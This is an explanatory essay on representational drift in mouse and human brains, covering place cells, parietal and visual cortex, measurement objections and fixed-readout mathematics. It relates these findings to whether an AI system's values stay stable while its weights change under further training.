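# Representational drift in brains and the stability of values in AI systems

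## What is representational drift, and why does it bear on the values of AI systems?

In representational drift, the neurons that respond to a given thing, and the way they respond, change gradually and cumulatively while performance on the task stays the same. Neuroscientists have reported it, mostly in mice, in several parts of the cortex and in the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory for places and events depends on. The finding bears on artificial intelligence because it shows that what a network does can stay stable while the parts that do it change, and people easily confuse stability in one with stability in the other. Developers who keep training an AI system and want its values to stay the same face a version of this problem.

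In a standard example, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues trained mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality (*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, 2017). The walls at the start of the stem were either white or black, and the mouse had to turn left at the junction if they were white and right if they were black. The walls further along looked the same on every run, so the mouse had to remember the colour until it reached the junction. Once the mice had mastered the task, the team recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links sensation to action, nearly every day for about a month. The mice stayed good at the task throughout, with accuracy above 90 per cent for weeks, according to Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (*Causes and consequences of representational drift*, 2019).

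On any one day, a typical neuron was briefly active at a particular point in the run, and the peaks of all the neurons together covered the maze from start to finish. A plot of the neurons in order of their peaks shows a clean diagonal. In a recording made weeks later, plotted in the same order, the diagonal has mostly disappeared. Many of the neurons have gone quiet, some have shifted their peak, and others that had no peak before now have one. Sorting the neurons by the new day's peaks restores the diagonal. Although the set of neurons with peaks had changed, they made up nearly the same share of active neurons as before.

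It would matter less if the mice could have done the task without this region. Driscoll and colleagues checked, in a separate group of mice, by using light to switch on inhibitory cells there. Performance fell from about 85 per cent correct to just above chance, and it did so even weeks after the animals had mastered the maze. (The effects of such silencing can spread to neighbouring tissue, as the team concedes.)

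### Neurons, codes and readouts

A neuron signals other neurons by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes. It connects to them at synapses, which can grow stronger or weaker. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate, and its tuning is whatever makes it fire, such as an odour or a place in a maze. The best-known example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Rubin, Geva and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, trace the discovery of place cells to the 1970s and note that researchers have long considered them a basis of lasting memory for where things happened.

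A single place cell is a poor guide to position. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) followed thousands of these cells in mice that ran back and forth on a familiar track. The average place field covered more than a quarter of the 84-centimetre track, and the researchers detected activity in a given field on only about one pass in six. The joint activity of many neurons, called the population code, carries much more information. It can be written as a vector of firing rates, r = (r₁, r₂, …, r_N), with one entry for each of N neurons.

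A readout is the rule by which a later stage gets information out of that list. The usual model is a weighted sum,

y = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N,

where each weight w says how much, and in which direction, a neuron counts. Suppose that neuron A fires at 10 spikes per second on white-cue runs and is silent on black-cue runs, that B does the reverse, and that the readout gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1. The sum is +10 on a white-cue run, which means "left", and −10 on a black-cue run, which means "right". Now let A fall silent and let a third neuron C, whose weight is zero, take over A's tuning. On white-cue runs the sum drops to 0. The population still holds the information, but the old rule no longer extracts it. This is the puzzle of drift in miniature, and real populations must either avoid it or repair it.

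"Readout" can mean either the brain's own downstream circuit or a decoder, which is a statistical model that an experimenter fits to recordings to guess, for example, where the mouse was. A decoder that guesses well proves that the recorded cells contain the information, but not that the brain uses it in the same way.

### How to follow the same cells for weeks

To show that a neuron's tuning has changed, researchers must know that they are recording the same neuron each time. Most of the recent evidence comes from calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows more brightly as calcium enters a firing neuron. Ziv and colleagues used a virus to make hippocampal neurons in mice produce such a protein, implanted a small glass tube above the neurons, and fixed a plate to the skull to hold a microscope weighing less than two grams. The microscope could film hundreds of cells at once while the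 mouse ran freely.

For each new session, the researchers put the microscope back, found the same patch of tissue and lined up the images. Their alignment error was under one micrometre, while the centres of neighbouring cells were at least six micrometres apart, so a spot that reappeared in the same place was very probably the same cell. Driscoll and colleagues matched cells in the parietal cortex by position and by the pattern of their neighbours, then compared every cell by eye across all days. Calcium imaging can still miss some activity. The protein that Ziv and colleagues used showed bursts of spikes well, but background noise easily hid the signal from a single spike.

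Implanted electrodes record spikes directly, and the experimenter identifies each neuron by the shape of its spikes. This is not fully reliable because, as Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022) point out in *Representational drift*, different cells can have similar spike shapes and the brain moves relative to the electrode. Recordings can still last for weeks: *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, a December 2023 news report in The Transmitter, describes electrodes that recorded responses to odours in the olfactory cortex of mice over 32 days.

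### The expectation that drift upset

Before such recordings, the common assumption was that a stable memory depends on a stable set of cells. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In the view that Driscoll and colleagues set out to test in 2017, an engram is a group of neurons that become active together every time the animal recalls what it learned. The Simons Foundation (2023) explains this view to general readers by saying that learning forms pathways between neurons, and that those pathways hold the information. In the hippocampus, the memory of a familiar room was thought to be a map, with the same pattern of place cells becoming active each time the animal returned. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (Keinath, Mosser and Brandon, 2022) describes how long recordings in mice came to challenge this view.

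The assumption had evidence behind it, some of which still stands. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* cites a series of studies in which stable groups of neurons encoded a memory. Limited instruments also made the assumption easier to hold. Jens-Bastian Eppler, who studies drift in the auditory cortex, recalls in Centre de Recerca Matemàtica's *What memory has to balance* that researchers used to have only snapshots of a few neurons at a time. He says that because they saw no change in behaviour, they took the resting brain to be largely stable. When several teams reported drift, nearly two decades before the Transmitter article, many colleagues attributed it to slipped electrodes or faulty analysis.

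Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist and engineer at Cambridge, told The Transmitter that the brain is like a country whose foreign policy can stay the same for decades while the politicians who make it come and go. The comparison is apt, but a foreign ministry has archives and handover meetings to maintain continuity, and it is much less clear what does this in the brain.

### What counts as drift, and what does not

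Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, define drift in a way that fits both brains and artificial networks. By their definition, drift is a change in the neural representation of a task that accumulates over time, without returning to where it began and without changing performance on the task. A task here is any group of inputs over which the system has to make decisions, such as a set of odours to tell apart.

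They also define drift in symbols. In a layered network, let h_l be the activity of layer l, so that h_l = h_(l−1) · w_l + ε, where w_l is the weights of the connections into that layer and ε is passing noise. Drift occurs when the weights change so that h_l differs between two points in time (Δh_l > 0), although the inputs x and the outputs y are the same at both. The formula is simplified, since it leaves out the nonlinear step that networks apply at each layer. It is also narrower than their own view, because elsewhere in the paper they accept that a lasting change in a neuron's excitability can cause drift without any change in the synapses.

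A change in internal responses counts as drift only if performance stays stable, which distinguishes drift from learning and forgetting. When an artificial network learns a second task without special precautions, its internal responses to the first task usually change a great deal, and its performance on that task collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is not drift because performance falls.

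Drift also differs from remapping, the change in place cells when the surroundings change. Ziv and colleagues put mice in two arenas that differed in shape, colour and orientation cues. Some cells had fields in different spots in the two arenas, or a field in only one of them. Rubin and colleagues observed both remapping and drift in the same animals. They let mice get used to two distinct tracks over 8 to 11 days, to minimise learning, and then imaged them on both tracks every other day for two weeks. The code for each track kept changing, but the two codes remained distinct.

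Drift is also different from noise, in which a neuron's response varies around an average from one hour to the next with attention, excitability and chance events at the synapses. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing recordings separated by longer and longer gaps. With noise alone, the difference between two sessions soon stops growing, whereas under drift it keeps increasing. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore recommend long studies with as many sessions as possible.

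They admit that the definition has a weakness, because it presupposes identical inputs and identical behaviour at both times. Animals and people rarely meet these conditions. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) had fourteen adults look freely at images in six sessions over two to four weeks. Where people looked on the same image differed more the further apart the sessions were, so showing someone the same picture twice does not necessarily deliver the same input.

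### A disputed name

Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey keep the term "representational drift" for continuity but object to both words. "Representation" suggests that the brain holds an internal map of the outside world, but a mouse that has to turn right at a certain cue can do so without an internal picture of the cue, as long as its neural activity evolves in a way that produces the turn. In physics, "drift" means movement with an overall direction, while random wandering is called diffusion. Nobody has yet established which of these the neural changes resemble.

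David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health objects to the term for a different reason. He told The Transmitter that it draws together people who work on fundamentally different systems and processes and "who are now talking past each other". He also doubts that responses should be expected to stay constant, since brains adapt all the time, even without formal learning, and he sees little use in one label for every departure from constancy.

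Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, suggest that the brain's representation consists of the similarities between things, encoded in the distances and angles between activity patterns (the geometry of the code). On that reading, the representation stays largely stable even as the tuning of single neurons drifts.

Leopold's worry about mixing unlike cases is a good reason to be careful when applying results from one brain region to another, and even more careful when applying them to machines. The objection to "representation" is easier to answer. Rule and colleagues use the word only for neural activity that correlates with stimuli, actions or cognitive variables in a task. This definition assumes no inner map, and it applies easily to artificial networks.

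### From synapses to weights

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes on a value called its activation. Weights correspond roughly to synapses, and activations to firing rates. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already capable network on a smaller, chosen body of material. Continual learning is training on one task after another without starting over.

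Many different settings of a neural network's weights can give the same loss, so the weights can keep moving among these settings after the network has stopped improving. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe representational drift this way, as an exploration of different configurations that all do the task equally well.

One large difference between AI systems and brains is that a deployed model's weights are normally frozen. The model's activations change with every word of a conversation, but its weights stay the same from one user to the next. By contrast, Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey cite evidence that the synapses of the hippocampus can turn over completely within a month. The analogy with drift therefore applies when an AI system's weights do change, during training, fine-tuning and continual learning. It also applies between released versions if the developer made the new version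 by training the old one further.

Artificial networks are far easier to examine than brains. A given unit keeps its position from one checkpoint of a training run to the next, so researchers with access to the weights can find it again without matching blurry spots in microscope images. They can also record every activation exactly.

### The fixed-carrier claim

In an AI system, a value is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations. This definition leaves open whether the system experiences anything. For example, a model values honesty in this sense if it gives users accurate answers when flattery would please them more, both on medical questions and on their business plans. The carriers of a value are the neurons, directions or weights that the tendency depends on at a given time. A direction is a pattern of activity across many units,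 like the weighted sum above.

The fixed-carrier claim is that a value stays stable only if the same internal carriers keep implementing it. It applies the engram assumption about memories to values. Under this claim, fixed carriers are necessary for a value to stay stable, but they may not be sufficient. If the claim is true, any training that changes the carriers of honesty puts honesty at risk, and developers would have reason to find those carriers and keep them fixed.

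The mice in the T-maze are a counterexample to the simplest version of the idea, at least for a single learned task. They kept turning left at the white cue while the parietal neurons informative about the cue changed. But a turn in a maze is one act in one setting, whereas a value has to show in behavior across many settings, including untested ones. A model's score on an honesty test could stay level while its conduct elsewhere shifted, and a definition of drift based only on performance on the tested task would miss that shift. The carrier of a value could also be something other than single neurons, such as a direction or a set of weights, which might stay fixed while the neurons change. Researchers still need to determine whether a value can persist when its carriers change at each of these levels and, if it can, what keeps it stable.

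## How much do neurons change, and is the change real?

Neuroscientists report different amounts of drift depending on the part of the brain, what the neurons respond to, and what counts as a change. Some of the reported drift may come from measurement errors, such as losing track of a cell under the microscope, or from changes in behavior, such as a mouse running slightly faster in the third week than in the first.

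### The hippocampus and the parietal cortex

Daniel Dombeck, a neurobiologist at Northwestern University, recalls in Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* that a 2013 paper on place cells "blew everyone's mind". For that paper, a Stanford team imaged four of the mice on the 84-centimetre track in ten sessions over 45 days and identified 2,960 cells in CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus.

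About 31 per cent of these cells were active in each session, but which cells were active changed from session to session. More than half were active in only one or two sessions, and fewer than 3 per cent were active in all ten. A cell that was active on one day had roughly a 60 per cent chance of being active five days later and a 40 per cent chance after thirty days. If the active cells had been drawn at random each day, the chance would have been about 31 per cent at any interval, so some continuity remained after a month.

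Place fields turned over faster. A cell with a field on one day had about a 25 per cent chance of having one again after five days and about 15 per cent after thirty. But the fields hardly changed position. When a cell had a field in two sessions, the median distance between the two was 3.5 centimetres, while the median field was 24 centimetres wide. Cells lost their fields and later regained them in the same spot. Using only the cells that two sessions had in common, a decoder could estimate the mouse's position with a median error of about 13 centimetres or less, even when the team had fitted it to recordings from thirty days before.

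Other findings on CA1 are less clear-cut. According to *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, several teams have found that most cells change their firing rates or the locations of their fields within days. By some measures, maps of the same place on different days can differ as much as maps of two different places. Still, a minority of cells can keep their tuning for months.

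Turnover was greater in the parietal cortex. Driscoll and colleagues took each cell with a reliable peak of activity on one day and checked whether it had a peak within 70 centimetres of the same point in the virtual maze on a later day. The likelihood fell steadily, and after several weeks it approached the level they got by shuffling the cells' identities. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) give the often-cited figures that, among neurons with strong location tuning, 60 per cent changed that tuning within two weeks and 80 per cent within thirty days.

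Driscoll and colleagues also examined which neurons distinguished white-cue runs from black-cue runs. On a given day, about 29 per cent of the active neurons did so better than chance. Of the cells identified on at least 15 days, most were informative on fewer than half of those days, and only about 2 per cent were informative on all of them. But only about 4.7 per cent of neurons switched from firing more on one kind of run to firing more on the other, compared with the 45 to 50 per cent that a random reshuffling of cells would have produced. Such a reversal harms a weighted-sum readout more than a neuron falling silent does, because it pushes the total towards the wrong turn instead of only weakening it.

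### Smell and vision

Drift also occurs in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. This was a surprise, because both of the previous areas lie several steps away from the senses and one might expect drift to fade closer to the eyes and nose. The evidence comes from the 32-day electrode recordings in mice that Schoonover, Fink and colleagues published in 2021. According to The Transmitter, the researchers could identify the odour a mouse was smelling from all the recorded cells together, but the individual cells that responded to it changed during the study. Experience seems to slow the drift. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* (Franco and Goard, 2024) summarises the piriform findings by saying that responses drift over days unless the animal meets the odour often.

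In the primary visual cortex (V1), the amount of drift depends on what the animal is watching. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed twelve awake mice the same two displays about once a week for five to seven weeks. One display consisted of gratings (moving stripes in various orientations), which most earlier work on the stability of V1 had used. The other was a 30-second film of natural scenes, which the mice saw thirty times per session.

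To put a number on drift, Marks and Goard compared how well a neuron's responses matched within a session (CC_within, a correlation coefficient) with how well they matched between two sessions (CC_between):

drift index = (CC_within − CC_between) / (CC_within + CC_between).

A neuron whose responses match as well across weeks as they do within an hour scores 0. A neuron whose match falls from 0.6 within a session to 0.2 between sessions scores 0.5. A neuron that responds reliably within each day but in unrelated ways on different days scores close to 1. Dividing by the sum of the two match values keeps the index from penalising neurons just for being noisy.

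Responses to the gratings barely changed. Of the neurons with a preferred orientation in the first session, 96 per cent still preferred the same one, or its immediate neighbour in the series, four to six weeks later. Responses to the film drifted more. A neuron might respond strongly at two moments of the film in one week, then a few weeks later lose one of those responses and gain one at a different moment. On average, the index was higher for the film than for the gratings in every later session, and in most mice the film's index kept rising.

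About a fifth of the neurons responded to both displays, and their responses, too, were steady for the striped gratings but drifted for the film. So it makes little sense to call a neuron stable or unstable without saying what it is responding to. Marks and Goard tested whether responses to the film drifted only because it ran without breaks, while grey screens separated the gratings. They cut the film into two-second pieces with pauses between them, ran the gratings without pauses, and found the same difference. In three of the twelve mice, however, the difference was small or absent, and the researchers could not say why.

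### Areas where responses stay the same

Some neurons hardly drift at all. The Transmitter reports a 2022 finding that cells in the rat motor cortex remain stable over long periods, and a 2014 study of monkeys in which neurons that respond to faces kept the same responses for up to a year. O'Leary told the magazine that drift seems smaller in the auditory, visual and touch areas than in the hippocampus or the posterior parietal cortex.

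Marks and Goard call the evidence on motor cortex inconclusive. Many teams have found highly stable responses there, while others have found that the tuning of single cells shifts even though the pattern across the group stays stable. Methods can also exaggerate stability as well as drift. Marks and Goard point out that an electrode lowered without seeing the tissue picks up the cells that fire most. If those cells happen to be steadier than their neighbours, the whole area will look steadier than it is.

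The olfactory bulb offers better evidence of stability, since researchers have imaged its cells directly. The bulb is the first stage of smell in the brain, and its output neurons, the mitral cells, send signals to the piriform cortex. Shani-Narkiss, Beniaguev and colleagues (2023), in *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*, imaged mitral cells while mice smelled eleven odours, and found that the responses remained similar over months. If that holds generally, drift in the piriform cortex cannot simply be copied from the bulb, and must arise in the cortex or its other connections. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because different laboratories recorded the bulb and the cortex, using different methods.

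Anaesthesia, however, changed the bulb's responses drastically. When Shani-Narkiss and colleagues trained and tested a decoder in the same state, it identified the right odour 52 per cent of the time in awake mice and 56 per cent in anaesthetised mice. When they trained it in one state and tested it in the other, accuracy fell to 18 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for guessing among the eleven odours. A change in the animal's state can therefore alter responses more in minutes than they changed over months, which matters for the sceptics' case below.

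Stability also varies within the hippocampus. Dong, Madar and Sheffield (2021), in *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience in new environments*, compared CA1 with neighbouring CA3 as mice learned new virtual environments. Place fields in CA1 appeared quickly but changed when the mouse returned a day later, while those in CA3 formed gradually and were more stable from day to day. The mice were still learning, so this is not drift in the strict sense, but it shows that two connected areas can differ widely in stability in the same animal and the same environment.

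The evidence from bats is the hardest to reconcile with the view that CA1 must drift. Franco and Goard cite recordings in which CA1 neurons kept a stable map of a bat's flight path for days and weeks. The bats flew highly reproducible routes in familiar surroundings, so place cells in mice may seem to drift because mice move less consistently on a track than bats do in the air.

Franco and Goard's own experiment tested whether different kinds of information in one population of neurons could drift at different rates. They studied the retrosplenial cortex, which helps to link surroundings with actions. Six mice learned that one wall pattern in a virtual maze called for a left turn of a joystick and another for a right turn. The researchers imaged 4,701 neurons over five consecutive days. The mice chose correctly on about 74 per cent of trials. Their mistakes helped the researchers to distinguish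 neurons that respond to the wall pattern from neurons that respond to the turn, because the two look the same if a mouse always chooses correctly.

The researchers trained classifiers on the first day's activity to tell which maze the mouse was in, which way it turned and whether it would get its reward, then tested them on the following days. Their accuracy held up better for the maze and the outcome than for the turn. A simpler comparison of each cell's responses from day to day also found that responses to the outcome were the steadiest, but it showed no clear difference between the maze and the turn. An average drift rate for a whole brain area can therefore hide large differences in how much each kind of information drifts.

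### Slipped electrodes and mistaken cells

The oldest objection to drift is that the researchers were not recording the same cells, and the 2013 place-cell data allow a good test of it. If the Stanford team had often confused one cell with another, fields that seemed to return would have belonged to different neurons and could have been anywhere along the track. Only about one in six would have fallen within seven centimetres of the old position by chance, because that window covers about a sixth of the track. Between 74 and 83 per cent did. Some mismatches could still have been mistaken for lost fields, but if they were common enough to explain most of the turnover, they would also have scattered the fields that came back.

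The calcium sensor could also miss single spikes, so a cell might have looked silent when it was not. The team accepted that better sensors might change its findings, but thought a large error unlikely because, to be missed, a neuron would have to encode the animal's position for an entire session without ever firing a detectable burst.

The best answer to this objection comes from Marks and Goard. They found that responses to the film changed while responses to the gratings did not, even in neurons that responded to both. If their microscope had slipped, or if they had confused neighbouring neurons, both sets of responses would have changed. The team also inspected every cell by eye in every session and kept 4,143 of 5,689. Cutting a window in the skull can inflame the tissue and speed up the turnover of synapses, which might have caused the change. The team therefore repeated the experiment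 in four mice whose skulls it had only thinned, and found a similar difference between film and gratings.

Opinion in the field has moved in the same direction. In April 2023 about a hundred neuroscientists met for four days at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia to discuss drift. Before the talks they voted on its possible explanations. According to The Transmitter, five of them voted that drift was largely a measurement artefact or the result of weak statistics and poor analysis. By the end of the meeting nobody definitely held that view. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and their votes are not evidence about neurons, but they do show that the debate at the meeting had shifted from whether the recordings were faulty to what the changes meant.

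### Small changes in behaviour

A harder objection is that the neurons do change, but other things may have changed too. A mouse may be sleepy in one session and alert in the next, or run at different speeds. Experimenters can remove some of these differences in advance. Rubin and colleagues, for example, alternated their two tracks between morning and afternoon sessions so that the body clock would not distort the comparison. But experimenters can't schedule a mouse's level of arousal.

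Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, measured how much changes in behaviour contribute to drift. They reanalysed public recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, in which awake mice saw a 30-second film many times, in two blocks more than an hour apart. For each showing, they listed the activity of the recorded V1 neurons second by second, then used the correlation between two lists to measure how similar the responses were. They used running speed and pupil width, which increases with arousal, as measures of the animal's state.

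Responses differed most between showings in which the pupil had changed most. Time alone had little effect, since responses changed little between the two blocks in mice whose state also changed little. The relation was weaker in one of the two datasets, where longer blocks gave a mouse's state more time to change within a block. The relation also appeared outside V1, even in the hippocampus.

Sadeh and Clopath considered two ways this could happen. Arousal might scale a neuron's response to the film up or down. In that case, how reliably a neuron responds to the film should be closely related to how strongly arousal affects it, but they found no such relation. The recordings fit better with a model in which each neuron's activity is the sum of two separate parts, one set by the film and the other by the animal's state. An experimenter who tracks only the film will then mistake changes in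 the second part for drift, even though each neuron still responds to the film and the animal's state in the same way.

This is a serious problem for studies that do not measure behaviour closely, but Sadeh and Clopath analysed recordings that covered only hours. Arousal that varies within an afternoon does not explain why responses become steadily less alike over a month, unless arousal also keeps moving in one direction throughout.

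Driscoll and colleagues had also tested whether behaviour could explain their results. For each parietal neuron on each day, they fitted a statistical model that predicted its activity from features of the mouse's behaviour, then applied that model to behaviour from another day. If the neuron had only been following small changes in how the mouse ran, the old model would still have predicted its activity. They found that the relation between activity and behaviour changed over weeks. The test can only account for the behaviour they measured.

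### Where the eyes go

Yuan and colleagues argue that an animal can perform just as well as before and still tilt its head or move its whiskers differently, which alters what reaches its senses. Their test case was human gaze, which shifted over the weeks and became more concentrated as the images grew familiar.

To test whether changes in where people looked could produce something that looks like drift, the team used CORnet-S, an artificial network whose layers roughly correspond to successive visual areas in primates. They dimmed the parts of each image that a person had looked at less in a given session and fed the result into the network. They kept the network's weights frozen, so only the input could change its activations. The further apart in time two sessions were, the more the activations differed, in all four of the network's main stages. The effect disappeared when the researchers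 shuffled the gaze data to remove any trend over time.

The experiment shows that changes in gaze can mimic drift, but Yuan and colleagues recorded no neurons, so it cannot establish whether such changes explain much of the drift in any real brain. The trend in gaze was also tiny compared with the ordinary variation between viewings, with the time between sessions explaining about 0.1 per cent of the differences (R² = 0.0012). The researchers present their account as an addition to internal drift, not a replacement for it.

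Their idea is most useful for the puzzle in V1. Small changes in gaze would disturb responses to a film but not to gratings, because stripes look much the same wherever the eye falls on them. Marks and Goard reported that eye movements could not explain their result, but Yuan and colleagues reply that the mouse study summarised pupil position only as an average for each session, which could miss finer changes. However, the effect may well be weaker in mice, because they have no fovea, the small central patch of sharp vision that makes gaze so important for people. Recordings that follow both the neurons and the exact direction of gaze for weeks could settle the question.

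### A world under control

Another way to deal with uncontrolled changes is to remove as many as possible. Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025) did this for place cells in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*. Mice ran on a treadmill, which measured their speed precisely, through a virtual maze that looked the same every time, while a cone over the nose delivered the same smells in every session (University of Illinois News Bureau, *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds*). Dombeck, the senior author, had expected the place cells to become more stable under these conditions (quoted by IFLScience).

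The place cells drifted even though the mice's surroundings and running were held nearly constant. Of 391 place cells found in six mice on the first day, 164, or 42 per cent, had the same place field on the fifth, according to the paper as quoted by IFLScience. Climer and colleagues also checked whether the remaining differences in surroundings or behaviour were related to the speed of drift, and detected no effect. With only six animals, they could have missed one. But if small changes in smell, sight or running were the main cause of drift in CA1, keeping them nearly constant should have made the place cells noticeably steadier.

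In the university's release, Dombeck says that the same experience will involve different neurons every time. This overstates the change. Since 42 per cent of the place cells kept their fields, it would be more accurate to say that the group changes in part, over days. In the 2013 study, 25 per cent of place cells had fields again after five days. Better controls may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different microscopes and different surroundings, so the comparison is weak evidence.

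A place cell's excitability, meaning how readily it fires, was the best predictor of whether it would drift. More excitable cells drifted less over the following days. This fits the suspicion that electrodes make some brain areas look too stable, since they tend to pick up cells that fire a lot. It is harder to reconcile with the 2013 study, which found no relation between how strongly or how often a cell was active and how many sessions it took part in. The older calcium sensor may have been too crude to detect a relation, or the two teams may have measured different things, since a cell's activity on the track also depends on its inputs.

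### How much of the change is internal?

None of these studies measures how much drift is internal and how much is external, so any estimate is a judgement. For CA1 in mice, most of the change over days is probably internal, meaning that it would continue even if the animal's surroundings and behaviour were exactly the same each time. The main evidence comes from Climer and colleagues, and a newer preprint by GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, adds to it. When the team inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, while mice explored familiar virtual surroundings, drift in CA1 fell markedly. Inhibiting these cells would not make it easier to identify the same CA1 cells under a microscope, or make the smells in the room more constant. It might conceivably change how the mouse behaves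 or what it attends to, so the result needs independent confirmation.

It is still unclear why the bats' place cells were stable. If reproducible behaviour were the reason, the mice on the treadmill should have had stable place cells too. The species may differ, or flying a fixed route may engage the hippocampus differently than running through a virtual maze does.

For V1, it is much less certain how much of the change is internal. Arousal accounts for a good deal of the change over hours, gaze might account for some of the change over weeks, and the drift appears mainly with the kind of display where gaze would matter most. The recordings don't prove that the brain rewires its picture of an unchanging world.

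The parietal cortex matters most for the fixed-carrier claim because the mice demonstrably needed the neurons that drifted there. Driscoll and colleagues criticised some earlier work, including the 2013 place-cell study, for using tasks that did not require activity in the recorded area. In the T-maze, they controlled the visual scene and accounted for measured behaviour, so much of the change there is probably internal too, but they did not control smell as Climer and colleagues later did. The tightest sensory control and the clearest proof that the animal needs the drifting neurons still come from separate experiments in different parts of the brain.

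## Can a fixed readout survive changing neurons?

The simplest explanation for the mice's steady performance in the T-maze would be that the changes in their parietal neurons don't affect the parts of the brain that use those neurons' signals. In a weighted sum, a fall in one neuron's activity can cancel a rise in another's. If the effects of drift always cancelled out this way, the readout could keep the same weights forever. This is the stable-subspace explanation of how behaviour survives drift.

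### Changes that leave the sum alone

Suppose that drift changes the activity r that a stimulus evokes by some amount d. The readout's weighted sum, w·r for short, becomes

w·(r + d) = w·r + w·d.

The output stays the same exactly when w·d = 0, that is, when d is orthogonal (at right angles) to w. This must hold for every stimulus, because drift can change the response to each one differently.

The directions of change that satisfy the equation form the readout's null space. The directions at right angles to these alter the output and form the readout's coding subspace. Any change in activity is the sum of a part in the null space and a part in the coding subspace.

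Each additional readout adds an equation that d must satisfy, which removes one dimension from the null space unless the new readout is a weighted sum of the others. With n neurons and k independent readouts, the null space has n − k dimensions. Rule and colleagues used separate weighted sums of parietal activity to decode a mouse's position, its speed and the direction it was facing. In one mouse, they followed 146 neurons across ten sessions. With that many neurons, three independent readouts would leave 143 dimensions in which activity could change without affecting any of the three outputs.

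If drift has no preferred direction and neurons greatly outnumber readouts, most of the drift should fall outside the coding subspace, so it might do little harm. The squared size of the drift is the sum of its squared components along n perpendicular axes, where n is the number of neurons. By symmetry, each axis gets 1/n of the total on average. If k of those axes span the coding subspace, that subspace gets k/n of the total on average. For three readouts and 150 neurons, the share is 2 per cent.

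That is a small share, but it accumulates. Suppose each day's drift has a squared size of 1 and a direction unrelated to the day before. On average, the squared sizes of unrelated steps add up, so after 50 days the drift within the coding subspace has a squared size of 50 × 0.02 = 1, the same as if one whole day's drift had fallen in that subspace. The typical error grows with the square root of time, or in direct proportion to time if the drift keeps heading the same way.

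The farther apart the readout's outputs are at the start, the longer it takes for the error to matter. A readout that gives +10 for "left" and −10 for "right" can be off by several units before the mouse turns the wrong way. Adding neurons reduces the share of drift that reaches the coding subspace, but never to zero, so a large population only postpones the failure of a fixed readout. The readout can last indefinitely only if some process keeps drift out of the coding subspace or undoes the part that gets in.

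Real drift may not be this orderly. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, point out that the same overall change can build up from small shifts across the whole population or from abrupt jumps in a few cells at a time. In recordings from the parietal and visual cortex, they found that drift does not follow a Gaussian random walk, the standard model of many small, independent steps. If a neuron with a large weight jumps, the readout's output changes suddenly. The 2 per cent figure is best treated as a benchmark for judging real drift rather than a forecast.

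### The same distances, a different readout

A readout can fail even when drift preserves the geometry of the code exactly. In a small example, three neurons respond to two stimuli, A and B. After some weeks of drift, the second neuron responds as the first used to, the third as the second used to, and the first as the third used to.

| | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Activity evoked by A | (4, 2, 1) | (1, 4, 2) |
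| Activity evoked by B | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Readout (1, 1, 1), for A and B | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Readout (2, 1, 0), for A and B | 10 and 2 | 6 and 5 |
| Readout (0, 2, 1), for A and B | 5 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Squared distance between A and B | 14 | 14 |

The readout (1, 1, 1), which weights all three neurons equally, is unaffected. Drift changed the response to A by (−3, 2, 1) and the response to B by (1, 1, −2). The entries of each change sum to zero, so both changes lie in this readout's null space. The output of the readout (2, 1, 0), however, fell from 10 to 6 for A and rose from 2 to 5 for B, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

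Yet the population distinguishes A from B as well as before. The squared distance between the two patterns was 3² + 2² + 1² = 14 before the drift and is 1² + 3² + 2² = 14 after it. A readout with the new weights (0, 2, 1) again gives 10 and 2.

Researchers may mean two different things when they call a code stable. If drift stays in the readout's null space, the readout keeps working with fixed weights. If drift preserves the geometry of the code, a readout as good as the old one exists, but some process has to find its weights.

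Neither claim implies the other. The readout (2, 1, 0) fails even though the geometry is intact. Conversely, if A came to evoke (7, 0, 0) and B (0, 0, 3), the readout (1, 1, 1) would still give 7 and 3, but the squared distance between the patterns would rise from 14 to 58.

Drift does the least harm when it adds the same change to every pattern. The distances between patterns then stay the same, and the output of any fixed readout shifts by the same amount for every stimulus. For example, adding (2, 0, 1) to both original patterns moves the outputs of the readout (2, 1, 0) from 10 and 2 to 14 and 6. The gap is still 8, so a later stage would only have to move its threshold for deciding between A and B.

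The distinction matters for the fixed-carrier claim because drift that stays in the null space leaves one direction in the population's activity with the same meaning, even as individual neurons join or drop out of the code. That direction could count as the fixed carrier. If drift preserves only the geometry, no direction has to keep its meaning, and behaviour stays stable only if the readout changes along with the code.

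### A month in enclosures of six shapes

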